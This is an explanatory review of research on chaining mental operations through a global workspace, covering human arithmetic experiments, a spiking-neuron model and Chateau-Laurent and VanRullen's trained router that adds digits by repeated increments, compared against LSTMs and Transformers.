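# Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen on Chaining Operations Through a Global Workspace

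## Why chaining operations is linked to consciousness

Global workspace theory, from cognitive science, holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store in the brain, the workspace, from which many specialised processes can use it. Such a store would let the brain chain operations, using the result of one as the input to the next, as when someone adds two to a number and then judges whether the total is more than five. Psychologists have asked whether people can chain operations on something they have not consciously seen. Modellers have asked whether a workspace is enough to make chaining possible, which they can test by building one. In 2025 Hugo Chateau-Laurent and Rufin VanRullen, of the CerCo laboratory in Toulouse, trained a small neural network to add digits by passing a number through a shared workspace one step at a time, and the network learned which of its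 parts to use at each step. They were motivated by a series of experiments on people and by an earlier model that Chateau-Laurent wired largely by hand.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars, who introduced global workspace theory, pictured the mind as a large collection of specialised modules, which he called processors. Each does one job quickly and habitually, such as extracting the meaning of a sentence. The information inside a module is unavailable to the others and stays unconscious. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the modules, including those that let a person speak or press a button. This is called broadcast, and Baars identified it with being conscious of something. The workspace has little room, so modules compete to put their content into it, and only some content gets in at any moment. According to the theory, this is why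 conscious thoughts come one after another.

In his master's thesis, *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons*, Chateau-Laurent (2020) explains that a stimulus can lose the competition in different ways. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to reach the higher levels of processing, even if the person attends to it. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough, but the person is attending to something else. It may still enter the workspace when attention shifts to it, if its activity has lasted until then.

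The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, with colleagues, turned the theory into a hypothesis about neurons, in which the workspace is a network of cells with long axons, mainly in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. These cells excite and inhibit one another over long distances, so that those coding a single content fire while the rest fall silent. Content enters the workspace abruptly, in a process they call ignition. About 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that the person reports seeing, a large positive wave (the P3) appears in scalp recordings, fast gamma oscillations grow stronger, and distant brain areas synchronise.

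The link concerns access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, action and report. Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to have an experience. Under Baars's working test, which concerns access consciousness, a person counts as conscious of an event if they can report it straight afterwards and someone else can check the report. The experiments below do not address why availability should come with any experience, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem. Chateau-Laurent also sets that problem aside.

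In a two-step task, a workspace could receive the stimulus, pass it to the module for the first operation, and then pass that module's result to the module for the second. The two modules therefore need no direct connection. This matters most for a task that someone has only just heard described, since practice has had no time to build a connection. A single module can learn a fixed sequence through enough repetition, but a new sequence requires flexible routing.

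### Adding two, then comparing with five

In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) studied a chained task that was about as small as possible. People saw one of the digits 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the simple task, they said whether it was smaller or larger than 5. In the chained tasks, they first added or subtracted 2, then compared the result with 5. The arithmetic wrapped around (8 plus 2 gave 2, and 2 minus 2 gave 8), so every result was one of the same four digits.

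| Digit shown | Result of adding 2 | Same side of 5 as the digit? | Result of subtracting 2 | Same side of 5 as the digit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | yes | 8 | no |
| 4 | 6 | no | 2 | yes |
| 6 | 8 | yes | 4 | no |
| 8 | 2 | no | 6 | yes |

People took 85 milliseconds longer on chained trials than on simple ones and made 4.3% more errors. Both numbers come from Chateau-Laurent's thesis and need checking against the original paper. He notes that the figures and analyses he reproduced differ from the published ones. He consulted Sackur but could not find out why, and he suspects mistakes in the data.

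A simple computer would finish the sum before starting the comparison. If people did the same, their response times in chained trials should depend on how far the result of the sum is from 5, because comparing 4 or 6 with 5 takes longer than comparing 2 or 8 with 5. This distance effect is well known in psychology and appeared in the simple task, but in chained trials it did not follow the result of the sum. Instead, Sackur and Dehaene found that people were slower and less accurate when the digit on the screen and the result of the sum lay on opposite sides of 5 (a 4 that became a 6) than when they lay on the same side (a 2 that became a 4). This congruence effect would not occur if the comparison used only the result, so the original digit was also affecting the comparison.

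The original digit could influence the comparison in two ways. The comparison may start only after the sum is finished, but use a blend of the result and the original digit. Or it may start on the original digit while the sum is still under way, and take in the result later. To test this, Sackur and Dehaene showed a first digit and then, after a variable delay, a second digit for people to compare with 5. On 66% of trials, the second digit was the result of applying the task's arithmetic to the first, so doing the sum early helped, though participants weren't told the proportion. If the comparison uses a blend, the length of the delay should make no difference. If it starts early, the first digit should influence responses at short delays and the result of the sum should influence them at longer ones. The responses followed the early-start pattern. Even when the digits are plainly visible,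 people run the two operations partly in parallel, and begin the comparison on the original digit instead of the sum.

In their last experiment, Sackur and Dehaene used backward masking, in which a second image follows the digit so closely that people fail to see the digit. Participants named the digit, reported the result of the arithmetic, compared the digit with 5, or did the full chained task. When they had not consciously seen the digit, they still did better than chance on the first three tasks, but no better than chance on the chained task.

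Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining depends on conscious control. Dehaene also co-authored a paper that offers a more deflationary reading, *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* (de Lange, van Gaal and colleagues, 2011). In that study, 16 people saw sequences of five arrows, masked either well or badly, and judged which direction was more common. They were right 81% of the time with clearly visible arrows and 60% with barely visible ones, so they were adding up evidence in both conditions. They discounted late arrows once the earlier ones had made the answer fairly clear, but only when the arrows were clearly visible. De Lange and colleagues suggest that the same decision process runs in both cases, but that poorly seen arrows supply so little evidence that it rarely reaches the threshold for a decision. They suggest that an unseen digit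 in the masked-digit task may likewise be too weak a signal to complete the first step, leaving the second step with no input.

Some made-up numbers show how easily a chain could fail for this kind of reason. Suppose that with unseen digits people get the sum right 35% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, and get comparisons right 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. If both weaknesses apply in turn, and wrong sums fall evenly on the other three digits, people will be right on 50.7% of chained trials. Few experiments could distinguish that from the 50% expected from guessing. The calculation assumes that comparing a number in one's head is as error-prone as comparing a masked one, which may be false. But performance would appear to drop to chance under either explanation, so the masking result alone cannot show whether consciousness plays a special role or a weak signal fades at each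 step.

### The dispute over unconscious arithmetic

A clear case of multi-step arithmetic on unseen numbers would count directly against Sackur and Dehaene's conclusion, and Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) reported one in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*. They used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing coloured patterns shown to one eye keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness, here for up to two seconds. The hidden picture was a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4. Participants then read aloud a visible number. If they read 2 faster than other numbers, they had presumably solved the sum, which requires using the 6 from the first subtraction in the second.

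Participants responded faster for subtraction, by roughly 15 milliseconds in an analysis that allows for differences in awareness. For three-number additions, which people find easier, Sklar and colleagues found no effect. They guessed that the answers to easy sums had faded before the visible number appeared, so they shortened the exposure, but again found an effect only for subtraction. They found an effect for addition only after changing both the sums and the task. The hidden sum now had two numbers (8 + 7), and participants judged whether a visible equation such as 9 + 6 = 15 was correct. Participants made errors on 3.2% of trials when the answers matched and 4.4% when they did not. Adding two numbers is a single operation, so that experiment has little to do with chaining, and the case for unconscious chaining rests on the subtractions.

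The evidence for unconscious arithmetic from Sklar and colleagues has not held up well. Shanks, in *Regressive research*, objected that they picked their unaware participants by testing awareness and excluding people who scored above chance. Such tests are noisy, so some people who saw a little will score at chance by bad luck and stay in the sample. According to Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017), the psychologists Moors and Hesselmann reanalysed the original data and found the statistical evidence much weaker than previously thought. The same article covers the retraction of a direct replication led by Karpinski. The template that reduced the raw data to averages contained an error, and after correcting it the team found no evidence of unconscious arithmetic. Karpinski may have published further work on the question, since Tal and Mudrik (2024) cite a 2019 paper of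 his alongside the one by Sklar and colleagues.

Tal and Mudrik tested a different claim from 2012, that people can do arithmetic flexibly by following instructions they cannot see. *No evidence for unconscious initiation and following of arithmetic rules* reports their two experiments, which both had high statistical power and found no evidence for the claim. Work outside arithmetic has had similar results. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025) reports five experiments with masked pairs of related and unrelated objects, in which people showed signs of registering the relation only when the pairs were visible.

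Some evidence points the other way, though it mostly concerns simpler kinds of combination. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) includes a review of studies in which people seemed to combine the meanings of two unseen numbers. In *Can the meaning of multiple words be integrated unconsciously?*, Van Gaal and colleagues (2014) masked a modifier and an adjective, such as "not" and "bad", and followed them with a visible noun, such as "murder". When the combination clashed with the noun, the N400, a brain response sensitive to mismatches of meaning, changed in much the same way whether or not people had seen the first two words. A later response, the P600, appeared only when they had seen them. So an unseen "not" can flip the sense of an unseen adjective. But readers have had a lifetime of practice with "not", whereas Sackur and Dehaene gave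 people a new procedure only a few minutes before they had to use it.

On balance, the evidence favours Sackur and Dehaene. Single operations can run on unseen stimuli, and some well-practised combinations probably can too, but no one has reliably shown that a newly instructed chain can. Most of this evidence consists of failures to find an effect, and Tal and Mudrik themselves caution that such failures don't prove there is none, though Bayesian analyses in some of the studies reduce this concern.

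### A workspace made of spiking neurons

In his 2020 thesis, Chateau-Laurent asked whether a workspace of simulated neurons could do the digit task and take as long as people do. Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo and Serge Thill of Radboud University supervised the work, and the three also presented the model as *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*. The model's neurons communicate by brief pulses, as real neurons do. Groups of these neurons represent each digit as a vector, which is a list of 96 numbers in most of the simulations.

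The model has five modules. Visual supplies the digit and Motor gives the answer. Add and Subtract are look-up tables that hold the right result for each of the four digits. Compare gathers evidence over time until it crosses a threshold. Between them sits the workspace, where candidate contents compete. The activation g of candidate j, which cannot fall below zero, changes according to

0.01 × dg_j/dt = input_j + Θ·H(g_j) − Σ_i β_ij·g_i

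Here H(g_j) is 1 when the candidate is active and 0 when it is not, so Θ acts as a bonus for whatever already occupies the workspace. This bonus keeps the content there after its input has gone, and a competitor enters only if its input exceeds the current content's by more than Θ. The last term is inhibition, where β is 1 between contents that compete and 0 between contents that can be held together, such as the taste of an apple and its colour.

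A router sets two signals for each module, one scaling what the module sends to the workspace and the other scaling what it receives. Chateau-Laurent wrote the router's rules himself. For chained addition, the router brings the digit from Visual into the workspace and lets Add receive it, then brings in Add's result and lets Compare receive that, then brings in Compare's result and passes it to Motor. Which rule fires depends on a memory of the task and a memory of the rule that fired last.

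One connection bypasses the workspace and runs straight from Visual to Compare, so the comparison starts on the digit shown before the sum is ready. Chateau-Laurent included this crosstalk connection to reproduce the congruence effect.

He then adjusted four of the model's properties, plus a fixed delay for seeing the digit and pressing the button, until the model's median response times came as close as possible to the human ones across three tasks and four digits. He simulated 30 participants and left out three that never got a chained subtraction right.

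| Difference in median response time | People | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chained tasks slower than simple task | 85 ms | 94 ms |
| Simple task: digits near 5 slower than digits far from 5 | 36 ms | 15 ms |
| Chained tasks: opposite sides of 5 slower than same side | 20 ms | 14 ms |

Unlike people, who make more mistakes when the digit and the result lie on opposite sides of 5, the model did worse when they lay on the same side. Chateau-Laurent refitted the model to both errors and response times, but the mismatch remained.

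Chateau-Laurent regards the response times as strong evidence for the model, because the pattern across tasks and digits did not differ significantly between the model and people (p = .213). That seems too generous. Failing to find a difference is weak support for there being none, the human data are themselves in doubt, and five adjustable quantities is a fair number for fitting twelve medians. The congruence effect can't count for much either, because the model contains a connection added to produce it. A more interesting result is that the distance effect vanished in the model's chained trials, as it had in the human ones. Chateau-Laurent can explain this by the congruence effect, which evens out the distance effect.

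The model shows that a workspace, a router and a little crosstalk are enough to produce roughly human response times on this task. This doesn't establish that the brain works this way, since a quite different design might fit equally well. Chateau-Laurent also simulated only the first of the four experiments, in which the digits were visible, and left the others for later. The model therefore doesn't yet explain why chaining fails when people do not see the digit. It does predict that each step in a chain should produce one P3 wave, when its result enters the workspace, whereas an earlier framework by Zylberberg and colleagues implies two. Scalp recordings could test this prediction.

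Chateau-Laurent also tried much longer chains. The model started from zero and had to add one up to 50 times, with a separate module for each addition so that it could not skip ahead. It completed all 50 additions in 82% of trials with vectors of 128 numbers, and in 52% with vectors of 96. Accuracy fell with length roughly as it would if every step had the same chance of success, which for 82% over 50 steps is about 99.6% per step. This suggests that a workspace can carry a long chain if each handover is nearly perfect, although nothing in this model had learned when to make the handovers.

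### A roadmap for building one from trained networks

VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, describe how one might build a workspace from networks that learn. Their modules are neural networks already trained for tasks such as recognising objects, processing language or controlling a robot arm. Each module has a latent space, an internal code that captures the important features of its domain, and modules generally cannot use one another's codes. The workspace is another latent space that learns to translate between them. Training relies largely on cycle consistency, which means that translating from one module's code to another's and back should return the original. This allows the system to learn even without matched examples. VanRullen and Kanai expect the workspace to be about as large as one module's code, or somewhat larger, but much smaller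 than all the codes combined. Only some information can therefore enter the workspace at once, so the system needs a way to select it.

In their proposal, attention selects which modules connect to the workspace, using a matching process borrowed from the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The current task produces a query, each module offers a key, and a module connects if its key matches the query. A very strong or surprising input has a master key that matches any query. Once a module connects, the workspace makes an internal copy of its code and translates it into the code of every other module. This translation is the broadcast. A module acts on what it receives only if it is connected too. When the system sees a tiger, the word "tiger" and a plan to run away both form inside the workspace, but the system speaks only if its speech module is connected and runs only if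 its motor module is connected.

VanRullen and Kanai treat broadcast as automatic and effortless, whereas chaining takes more effort. They describe chaining as composing functions, in which the system applies one module's ability to another module's representation. With enough modules, the possible combinations are almost unlimited, but attention has to recruit the modules one function at a time, which makes the process slow and sequential. They connect it with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called system 2, or deliberate thinking. Sackur and Dehaene's participants needed extra time for chained trials, as one would expect if people also chain operations in this slow, sequential way.

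Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen think the workspace corresponds more naturally to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness, and that its practical advantages do not depend on the latter. They allow that certain features, such as the two-way link between a sensory module and the workspace, might also favour phenomenal consciousness, but they regard that as an empirical question whose answer may depend heavily on which measure of consciousness one uses.

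The roadmap is a proposal and includes no trained system, though VanRullen and Kanai point out that every component already existed separately. The problems they left open include how attention could learn what to admit to the workspace and what objective to train it on.

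## How the network is built and what it learns

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, trained the attention that the roadmap had left unsolved, using a simple objective of getting a sum right as early as possible. They compare the task to how young children add. A child who doesn't yet know 3 + 2 by heart may start at 2 and count up three times, and only later recalls the answer from memory. The network has a module that adds one and a router that has to learn how many times to use it.

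### The task

The network adds two numbers and keeps the last digit of the total, S = (A_L + A_R) mod 10, so 7 + 5 gives 2. The right addend, A_R, is a digit from 0 to 9, which the network receives once, at the first of 20 time steps. The left addend, A_L, goes to the router as an ordinary number and runs from 1 to 9 in training, which makes 90 possible problems. Only the right addend passes through the workspace, while the left addend sets how many times the network adds one.

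At every time step the network gives each of the ten digits a probability. The training loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over all the steps:

loss = −(1/20) × Σ_t log p_t(S)

Here p_t(S) is the probability the network assigns to the correct sum at step t. A step adds nothing to the total if that probability is 1, and about 2.3 if the network spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits. Since every step counts, the loss is lowest when the network reaches the answer early and keeps giving it.

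### Three modules and four equations

The input module takes in the right addend, the increment module adds one, and the output module gives the answer. The workspace between them is a vector of ten numbers. The router is an LSTM, a recurrent neural network with a gated memory. At each step, it updates this memory and produces one score per module. The softmax function turns the scores into gates, which are positive numbers that sum to 1. The modules compete for the workspace because opening one gate closes the others.

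Four equations describe what happens at time step t, where W is the content of the workspace and g_V, g_O and g_D are the gates of the input, increment and output modules:

V(t) = E(A_R) if t = 0, and 0 otherwise

D(t) = g_D(t) · d_D(W(t − 1))

O(t) = o(g_O(t) · W(t − 1))

W(t) = g_D(t) · e_D(D(t)) + g_O(t) · O(t) + g_V(t) · e_V(V(t))

V is the state of the input module, and E is whatever converts the right addend into a code that this module can use. The input module is empty after the first step. D is the state of the output module, from which the researchers read the answer, and the decoder d_D translates the workspace's content into that module's code. O is the result of the increment module, and o is the operation of adding one. In the last equation, the workspace's new content is the sum of what the three modules send, each scaled by its gate. The encoders e_V and e_D translate the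 input and output modules' codes into the workspace's code. The increment module works directly on the workspace's code, so it needs no encoder or decoder.

Here is 3 + 2, with the router opening one gate fully at each step:

| Time step | Open gate | Workspace before | Workspace after | Answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | input | empty | 2 | none |
| 1 | increment | 2 | 3 | none |
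| 2 | increment | 3 | 4 | none |
| 3 | increment | 4 | 5 | none |
| 4 | output | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 to 19 | output | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The workspace has no term for holding its own content. W(t) depends on W(t − 1) only through the increment and output modules, so a number survives from one step to the next only by passing through one of them. The increment module changes the number, while the output module returns it unchanged but also gives it as the answer. If the router opens the input gate after the first step, the workspace receives nothing and loses the number. Chateau-Laurent's 2020 model avoided this with a bonus for whatever already occupied the workspace. The lack of storage does no harm here because addition by counting never requires the network to set a number aside. A task that required saving an intermediate result for later would need another module to store it.

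### The one-hot model

In the simpler of their two versions, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen set everything by hand except the router. They represent each digit as a vector of ten numbers, all 0 except for a 1 whose position identifies the digit. The encoders and decoders pass this vector on unchanged. The increment module moves the 1 to the next position, or from the last position back to the first, so that 9 becomes 0.

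The router learns which gates to open by reducing the loss, without being shown the correct sequence. Because the gates vary smoothly between 0 and 1, the training procedure can calculate how a small change in any gate at any step would change the loss, and adjust the router accordingly. After training, the router opens the input gate, then the increment gate as many times as the left addend requires, then the output gate.

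The router also has to open the gates almost completely, because the increment gate appears twice in the equations, scaling both what the increment module receives and what it sends back. In the one-hot model the increment only moves numbers around, so the two scalings multiply. With a gate of 0.9, each increment leaves 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the signal, and nine increments leave about 0.15. With a gate of 0.99, about 0.83 would remain. A faded signal can still give the right answer. If the other 0.1 goes to the output gate, a small part of the signal (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) is not incremented at each step, and after nine steps the correct digit has a value of 0.15, while the digit just below it has 0.017. But the fading makes the network less confident, which raises the loss and pushes the router towards gates near 1.

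The one-hot model gets all 90 problems right, but its router has learned only nine sequences of gates. The router receives only the left addend, which takes nine values, and the hand-built modules treat all ten digits alike, so gates that work for 3 + 2 must also work for 3 + 7. The 90 problems also include those the router trained on, and Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen chose its size and training settings by searching for the best test accuracy. The perfect score therefore shows that the loss can teach the router the right sequences, which was the open question. It doesn't show how the router handles new left addends, which is covered by separate tests against standard networks.

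It is also unclear how Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen scored the model. They write, "We evaluate accuracy on the model's output averaged over time steps." If this means scoring each step and averaging the scores, 100% is impossible, because no answer can appear until the increments are done. The correct answer can be present for at most 18 of the 20 steps when the left addend is 1, and at most 10 when it is 9, so the best possible average over all nine left addends would be about 70%. If they instead averaged the 20 outputs into one and checked which digit came out highest, the early steps would hardly matter and 100% would be possible. The second reading is more likely, but they don't mention the problem or say how they resolved it.

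### The MNIST model

In the second version, the right addend is an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the modules are neural networks that have to learn their tasks. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen trained this model in four stages and froze the result of each stage before starting the next.

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen began with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 12 numbers, and then rebuilds the image from it. This network learns from the images without digit labels. Its encoder is the E in the first equation.

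The next stage connects the image code and the digit labels to the workspace. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, had already linked an image module and a language module in this way, and the MNIST model reuses their four training losses:

| Loss | What it asks of the encoders and decoders | Uses matched images and labels? |
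| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | An image of a 3 and the label 3 should give similar workspace vectors, and an image of a 3 and the label 7 should not | yes |
| Translation | Going from the image through the workspace to a label should give 3, and going from the label 3 should give the image's code | yes |
| Demi-cycle | Going from a label into the workspace and straight back should return the same label, and likewise for an image | no |
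| Full cycle | Going from a label to an image code and back, through the workspace both times, should return the same label, and likewise starting from an image | no |

The cycle losses alone can't ensure that the network translates correctly. If it translated every 3 into an 8 and every 8 back into a 3, each round trip would end where it began, and the full-cycle loss wouldn't penalize the error. Some matched examples are needed to rule out such swaps, though Devillers and colleagues found that relatively few are enough. On pictures of simple shapes with coded descriptions, a system that also used the cycle losses did about as well with 5,000 matched pairs as a fully supervised one did with 30,000. They also argue that the contrastive loss alone doesn't produce a global workspace. It trains only the encoders, so modules learn to write to the shared space but not to read from it, which broadcast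 requires.

After this stage, images of the same digit lie closer together in the workspace than they did in the autoencoder's code. The silhouette coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are better separated. The digits score −0.03 as raw pixels, 0.15 in the autoencoder's code and 0.23 in the workspace. Some improvement was to be expected, since the labels helped train the workspace. Devillers and colleagues had only two modules and left competition between them for later work, so their system did not need a router.

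The increment module comes third. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen replaced the router with the correct sequence of gates, opening the input gate once, the increment gate as many times as the left addend, and the output gate once. They trained the module on 10,000 examples by comparing the output with the correct sum. The training set no target for the workspace's contents after each increment, so the module had to learn an operation that gives the right digit when repeated the right number of times. Examples with a left addend of 1 make this easier because the correct output is the next digit. The module learned a close equivalent of the hand-built shift, including the step from 9 back to 0.

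They trained the router only after that, with all the other parts frozen, and it learned to use the increment module the right number of times. The MNIST model was 90.0% accurate on test images, compared with 10% for guessing.

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen don't say where the remaining errors come from. The image encoder may misread some handwriting, or the increment module may distort the number over repeated passes. If the increment module caused every error and were equally likely to fail at each use, a failure rate of about 2% per use would bring average accuracy down to 90%. The true rate is probably lower, because some handwritten digits are hard to read. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen also plotted the model's output for every combination of addends at the step where the output gate is most open, and all the answers were correct. The router's timing therefore seems correct, at least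 at the moment of answering.

The router often goes back to incrementing after it has given the answer. In an example with 9 + 0, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen translated the workspace's content back into images at each step. The images run from 0 up to 9, the output gate opens, and then the workspace fills with shapes that resemble no digit. These shapes never reach the output module, so the trial still counts as correct. The behaviour is odd, though, because the loss covers all 20 steps and should penalise the router for moving on from a correct answer. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen expect better training settings to fix this. The router can't close every gate, since the gates always sum to 1, but it could leave the output gate open, as in the worked sum above.

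The MNIST model learns more than the one-hot model, but the researchers still decided a good deal in advance. They chose the three modules, assigned one of them to add one, and trained it with a sequence of gates that already solved the task. The router then had to rediscover that sequence with a working increment module already in place. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen did not try to train both at once from correct sums alone, which would be harder. Training would do little to steer the router toward a module that can't yet add one, and the module can't learn to add one unless it is used the right number of times.

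### A router that cannot read the workspace

In both models the router receives only the left addend, with no information about the right addend, the workspace or the state of any module. Given a 3, it produces the same gates whether the workspace holds a 2, a 7 or a meaningless blur. It learns a timed schedule and uses its own memory to count the steps. If an increment went wrong, the router could not detect the error and would continue as before.

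Part of the addition happens outside the workspace. The workspace holds the running total, but the router holds the number of increments remaining, which no module can access. Chateau-Laurent's hand-written router of 2020 also kept track of its place in the sequence outside the workspace. The 2025 router advances on it by learning its schedule from the answers alone.

Letting the router read the workspace would not help much with this task. A 4 in the workspace could be the finished sum of 2 + 2 or an intermediate step in 3 + 3, so the router would have to count anyway. Reading the workspace would matter for instructions such as "keep adding one until you reach 7" or "add two, and if the result is more than five, subtract three", which a router can't follow without receiving the last result, because the next operation depends on it. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen call their router relatively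 simple and suggest extending it so that the gates respond to the content of the workspace and the modules, as envisaged in the roadmap.

In *Tester nos théories cognitives avec l'Intelligence Artificielle (IA) moderne*, an article for French neuroscientists, VanRullen writes that attention might select a module because its information is striking in itself, because that information is useful at that moment, or because the module is due to act in a planned sequence of operations. He describes two controllers then in development, one that picks the least noisy of several sources and one that adds by calling an increment module repeatedly. The project report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, also lists the two controllers as separate pieces of work.

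Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, a team that includes VanRullen, built the controller that deals with noise. Its gates do depend on content. Several modules, such as one for images and one for text, encode what they have into the workspace at the same time. The system first mixes these encodings in equal parts and computes a query from the mixture. It then computes a key from each module's encoding and gives more weight to modules whose keys match the query:

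weight of module i = softmax(key_i · query)

The workspace's final content is the mixture with these new weights. In one experiment, the team described simple shapes by an image, a text and a list of attributes, and added noise to two of the three. The system had to identify which source was still clean in each example. Its attention mechanism has about 4,500 adjustable numbers, against 93,000 or more in the two rival systems. It did better than both at most noise levels not used in training. After training on one classification task, such as judging a shape's colour, it worked almost as well on the other four without retraining. When the team trained it with one source always noisy and then tested it with that source sometimes clean, accuracy fell by less than 5%.

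They also tested it on predicting film genres from posters and plot summaries. On a measure that averages over genres, the system scored 65.3 with attention and 60.4 when it weighted the sources at random. The score with attention was the highest among the systems they compared, though they warn that the systems were trained too differently to be ranked directly. The comparison with random weights is more informative, and shows that selecting by content helps even without added noise.

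Chaining needs a different kind of selection. This mechanism selects which sources to rely on, once for each example. It does not choose between operations such as adding one, and its query comes from the sources themselves, whereas in the roadmap the query comes from the current task. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues used only static data, but they say the mechanism could in principle run repeatedly over many time steps, and they call this a logical next goal.

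## The comparison with LSTMs and Transformers

A network that has learned to add by counting should handle left addends absent from its training, because a larger one only requires more repetitions of the same step, while a network that has memorised its answers should not. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen therefore retrained the one-hot model from scratch without some left addends and tested it on those. The missing left addend lies inside the training range in interpolation and outside it in extrapolation, as when the network trains on 1 to 7 and then has to add 9.

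Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen gave the same tests to two models without modules or a workspace: an LSTM and a small decoder-only Transformer, in which each time step can use information from earlier steps but not later ones. Both ran for 20 steps, received the left addend at every step and the right addend only at the first, and gave an answer at every step. The researchers trained both on the same loss and chose their settings with the same automatic search. The search selected for high accuracy on a random fifth of the tasks, so it did little to favour settings that extrapolate.

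The workspace model did significantly better than the LSTM and the Transformer in every condition except training on 1 to 7 and testing on 8. All three networks solved some of the unseen problems, but the LSTM and the Transformer did worse the further the left addend lay outside the training range. The exception is the shortest possible extrapolation, so these two networks may have learned a trend that extends one step beyond their training range.

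### The size of the networks

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen add that their model performs better with fewer parameters. They list each network's settings but not its total number of parameters, which readers can calculate with standard formulas. An LSTM layer with n inputs and h units has 4h(n + h + 2) parameters, and a Transformer layer of width d has about 12d².

| Network | Layers | Width | Parameters (estimate) |
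| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router of the workspace model | 1 | 128 | 67,000 |
| LSTM | 4 | 96 | 265,000 |
| Transformer | 3 | 64 | 150,000 |

The claim holds for the one-hot model. Its increment module adds only a fixed ten-by-ten table of numbers, but that table already contains the arithmetic, which is one reason a small router is enough. The search determined the sizes of the standard networks, and Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen don't report how smaller versions performed.

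### Signs of counting

If a network adds in steps of one, its confidence should take longer to rise as the left addend grows. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen measured confidence as the highest value in the output. In the workspace model, confidence rose later for larger left addends, and the delay grew linearly. In the LSTM and the Transformer, confidence hardly depended on the left addend or the time, because these networks produced answers from the start.

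The delay is weak evidence about what the workspace model learned. No setting of the gates could give the right answer before the increments were done, and the analysis covers only trials the model got right, so the delay had to appear.

Their other analysis compares hidden states, the numbers in a network's last internal layer. They used the router's state at step 2 with a left addend of 1, when it should open the output gate, as a reference. They then measured how closely this state resembled the router's states at every other step and for every other left addend. If the router counts, the same state should appear one step later each time the left addend increases by 1, at step 3 for an addend of 2 and step 4 for an addend of 3. They found this pattern and concluded that the router had learned to count, using something like a number line. The states of the LSTM and the Transformer barely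 changed from step to step and differed from one left addend to the next.

Some of this pattern also follows from getting the answer right. The gates depend on the router's state, so all the states that open the output gate must have something in common. But three gate scores constrain only a small part of a 128-number state, so the router could have produced the same gates from quite different states for each left addend. It didn't, which supports the idea that the router counts. Its success on left addends missing from training is stronger evidence, since a router that had memorised a separate schedule for each left addend would have had none for the new ones.

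The workspace model's accuracy also rose abruptly during training, which Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen liken to a sudden insight. A more mundane explanation is that when the router finds the right sequence of gates for a left addend, the model's answers to ten problems become correct at once.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The router probably counts, but it is itself an LSTM and keeps its count outside the workspace. If the router opened the correct gates fully, the one-hot model would add any left addend up to 18 without error, because its hand-built modules can't fail and 20 steps allow 18 increments. So the generalisation tests measure only how well the router extends its gating schedule to new left addends.

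The LSTMs and Transformers have a harder task than the router, because they must learn addition itself, including the step from 9 back to 0. With all nine left addends in training, the router must learn nine sequences of gates, while the standard networks must learn 90 answers. It isn't built into their design that a left addend of 3 moves every digit by the same amount.

The loss also pushes the LSTMs and Transformers towards memorising, because it rewards early answers. For left addends from 1 to 9, a network that counted silently before answering would go an average of six steps without an answer. This would add about 0.69 (6/20 × 2.3) to its loss, while a network that had memorised the answers could bring its loss close to zero. The workspace model also incurs this added loss, but it has no faster way to reach the answer.

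A loss of this kind can hurt extrapolation. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, found this with a Transformer that applies one block of layers repeatedly. The network had to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, and each pass through the block could carry information across only one link. It trained on paths of up to five links. When the loss counted only the final pass, a fairly wide version of the network was 84% accurate on ten-link paths. When the loss gave even a tenth of its weight to an average over all passes, accuracy fell to chance (50%). The networks trained this way had learned to guess early. They were right on 65–69% of 12-link problems after a single pass, when they could not yet have traced the path. The addition task encourages early guessing even more, because an immediate answer can be correct.

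The Transformer has its own handicap, because it processes all 20 time steps in parallel without reading its own outputs. It can't use each step to add one to the previous step's result, so any chain of dependent operations has to fit into its three layers. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) describes extra positions as adding width to the computation and repeated layers as adding depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) draws a similar contrast between filler positions and chain of thought, in which a model reads back what it has written. A three-layer Transformer can still learn to add digits, but it has little room to do so by nine separate increments.

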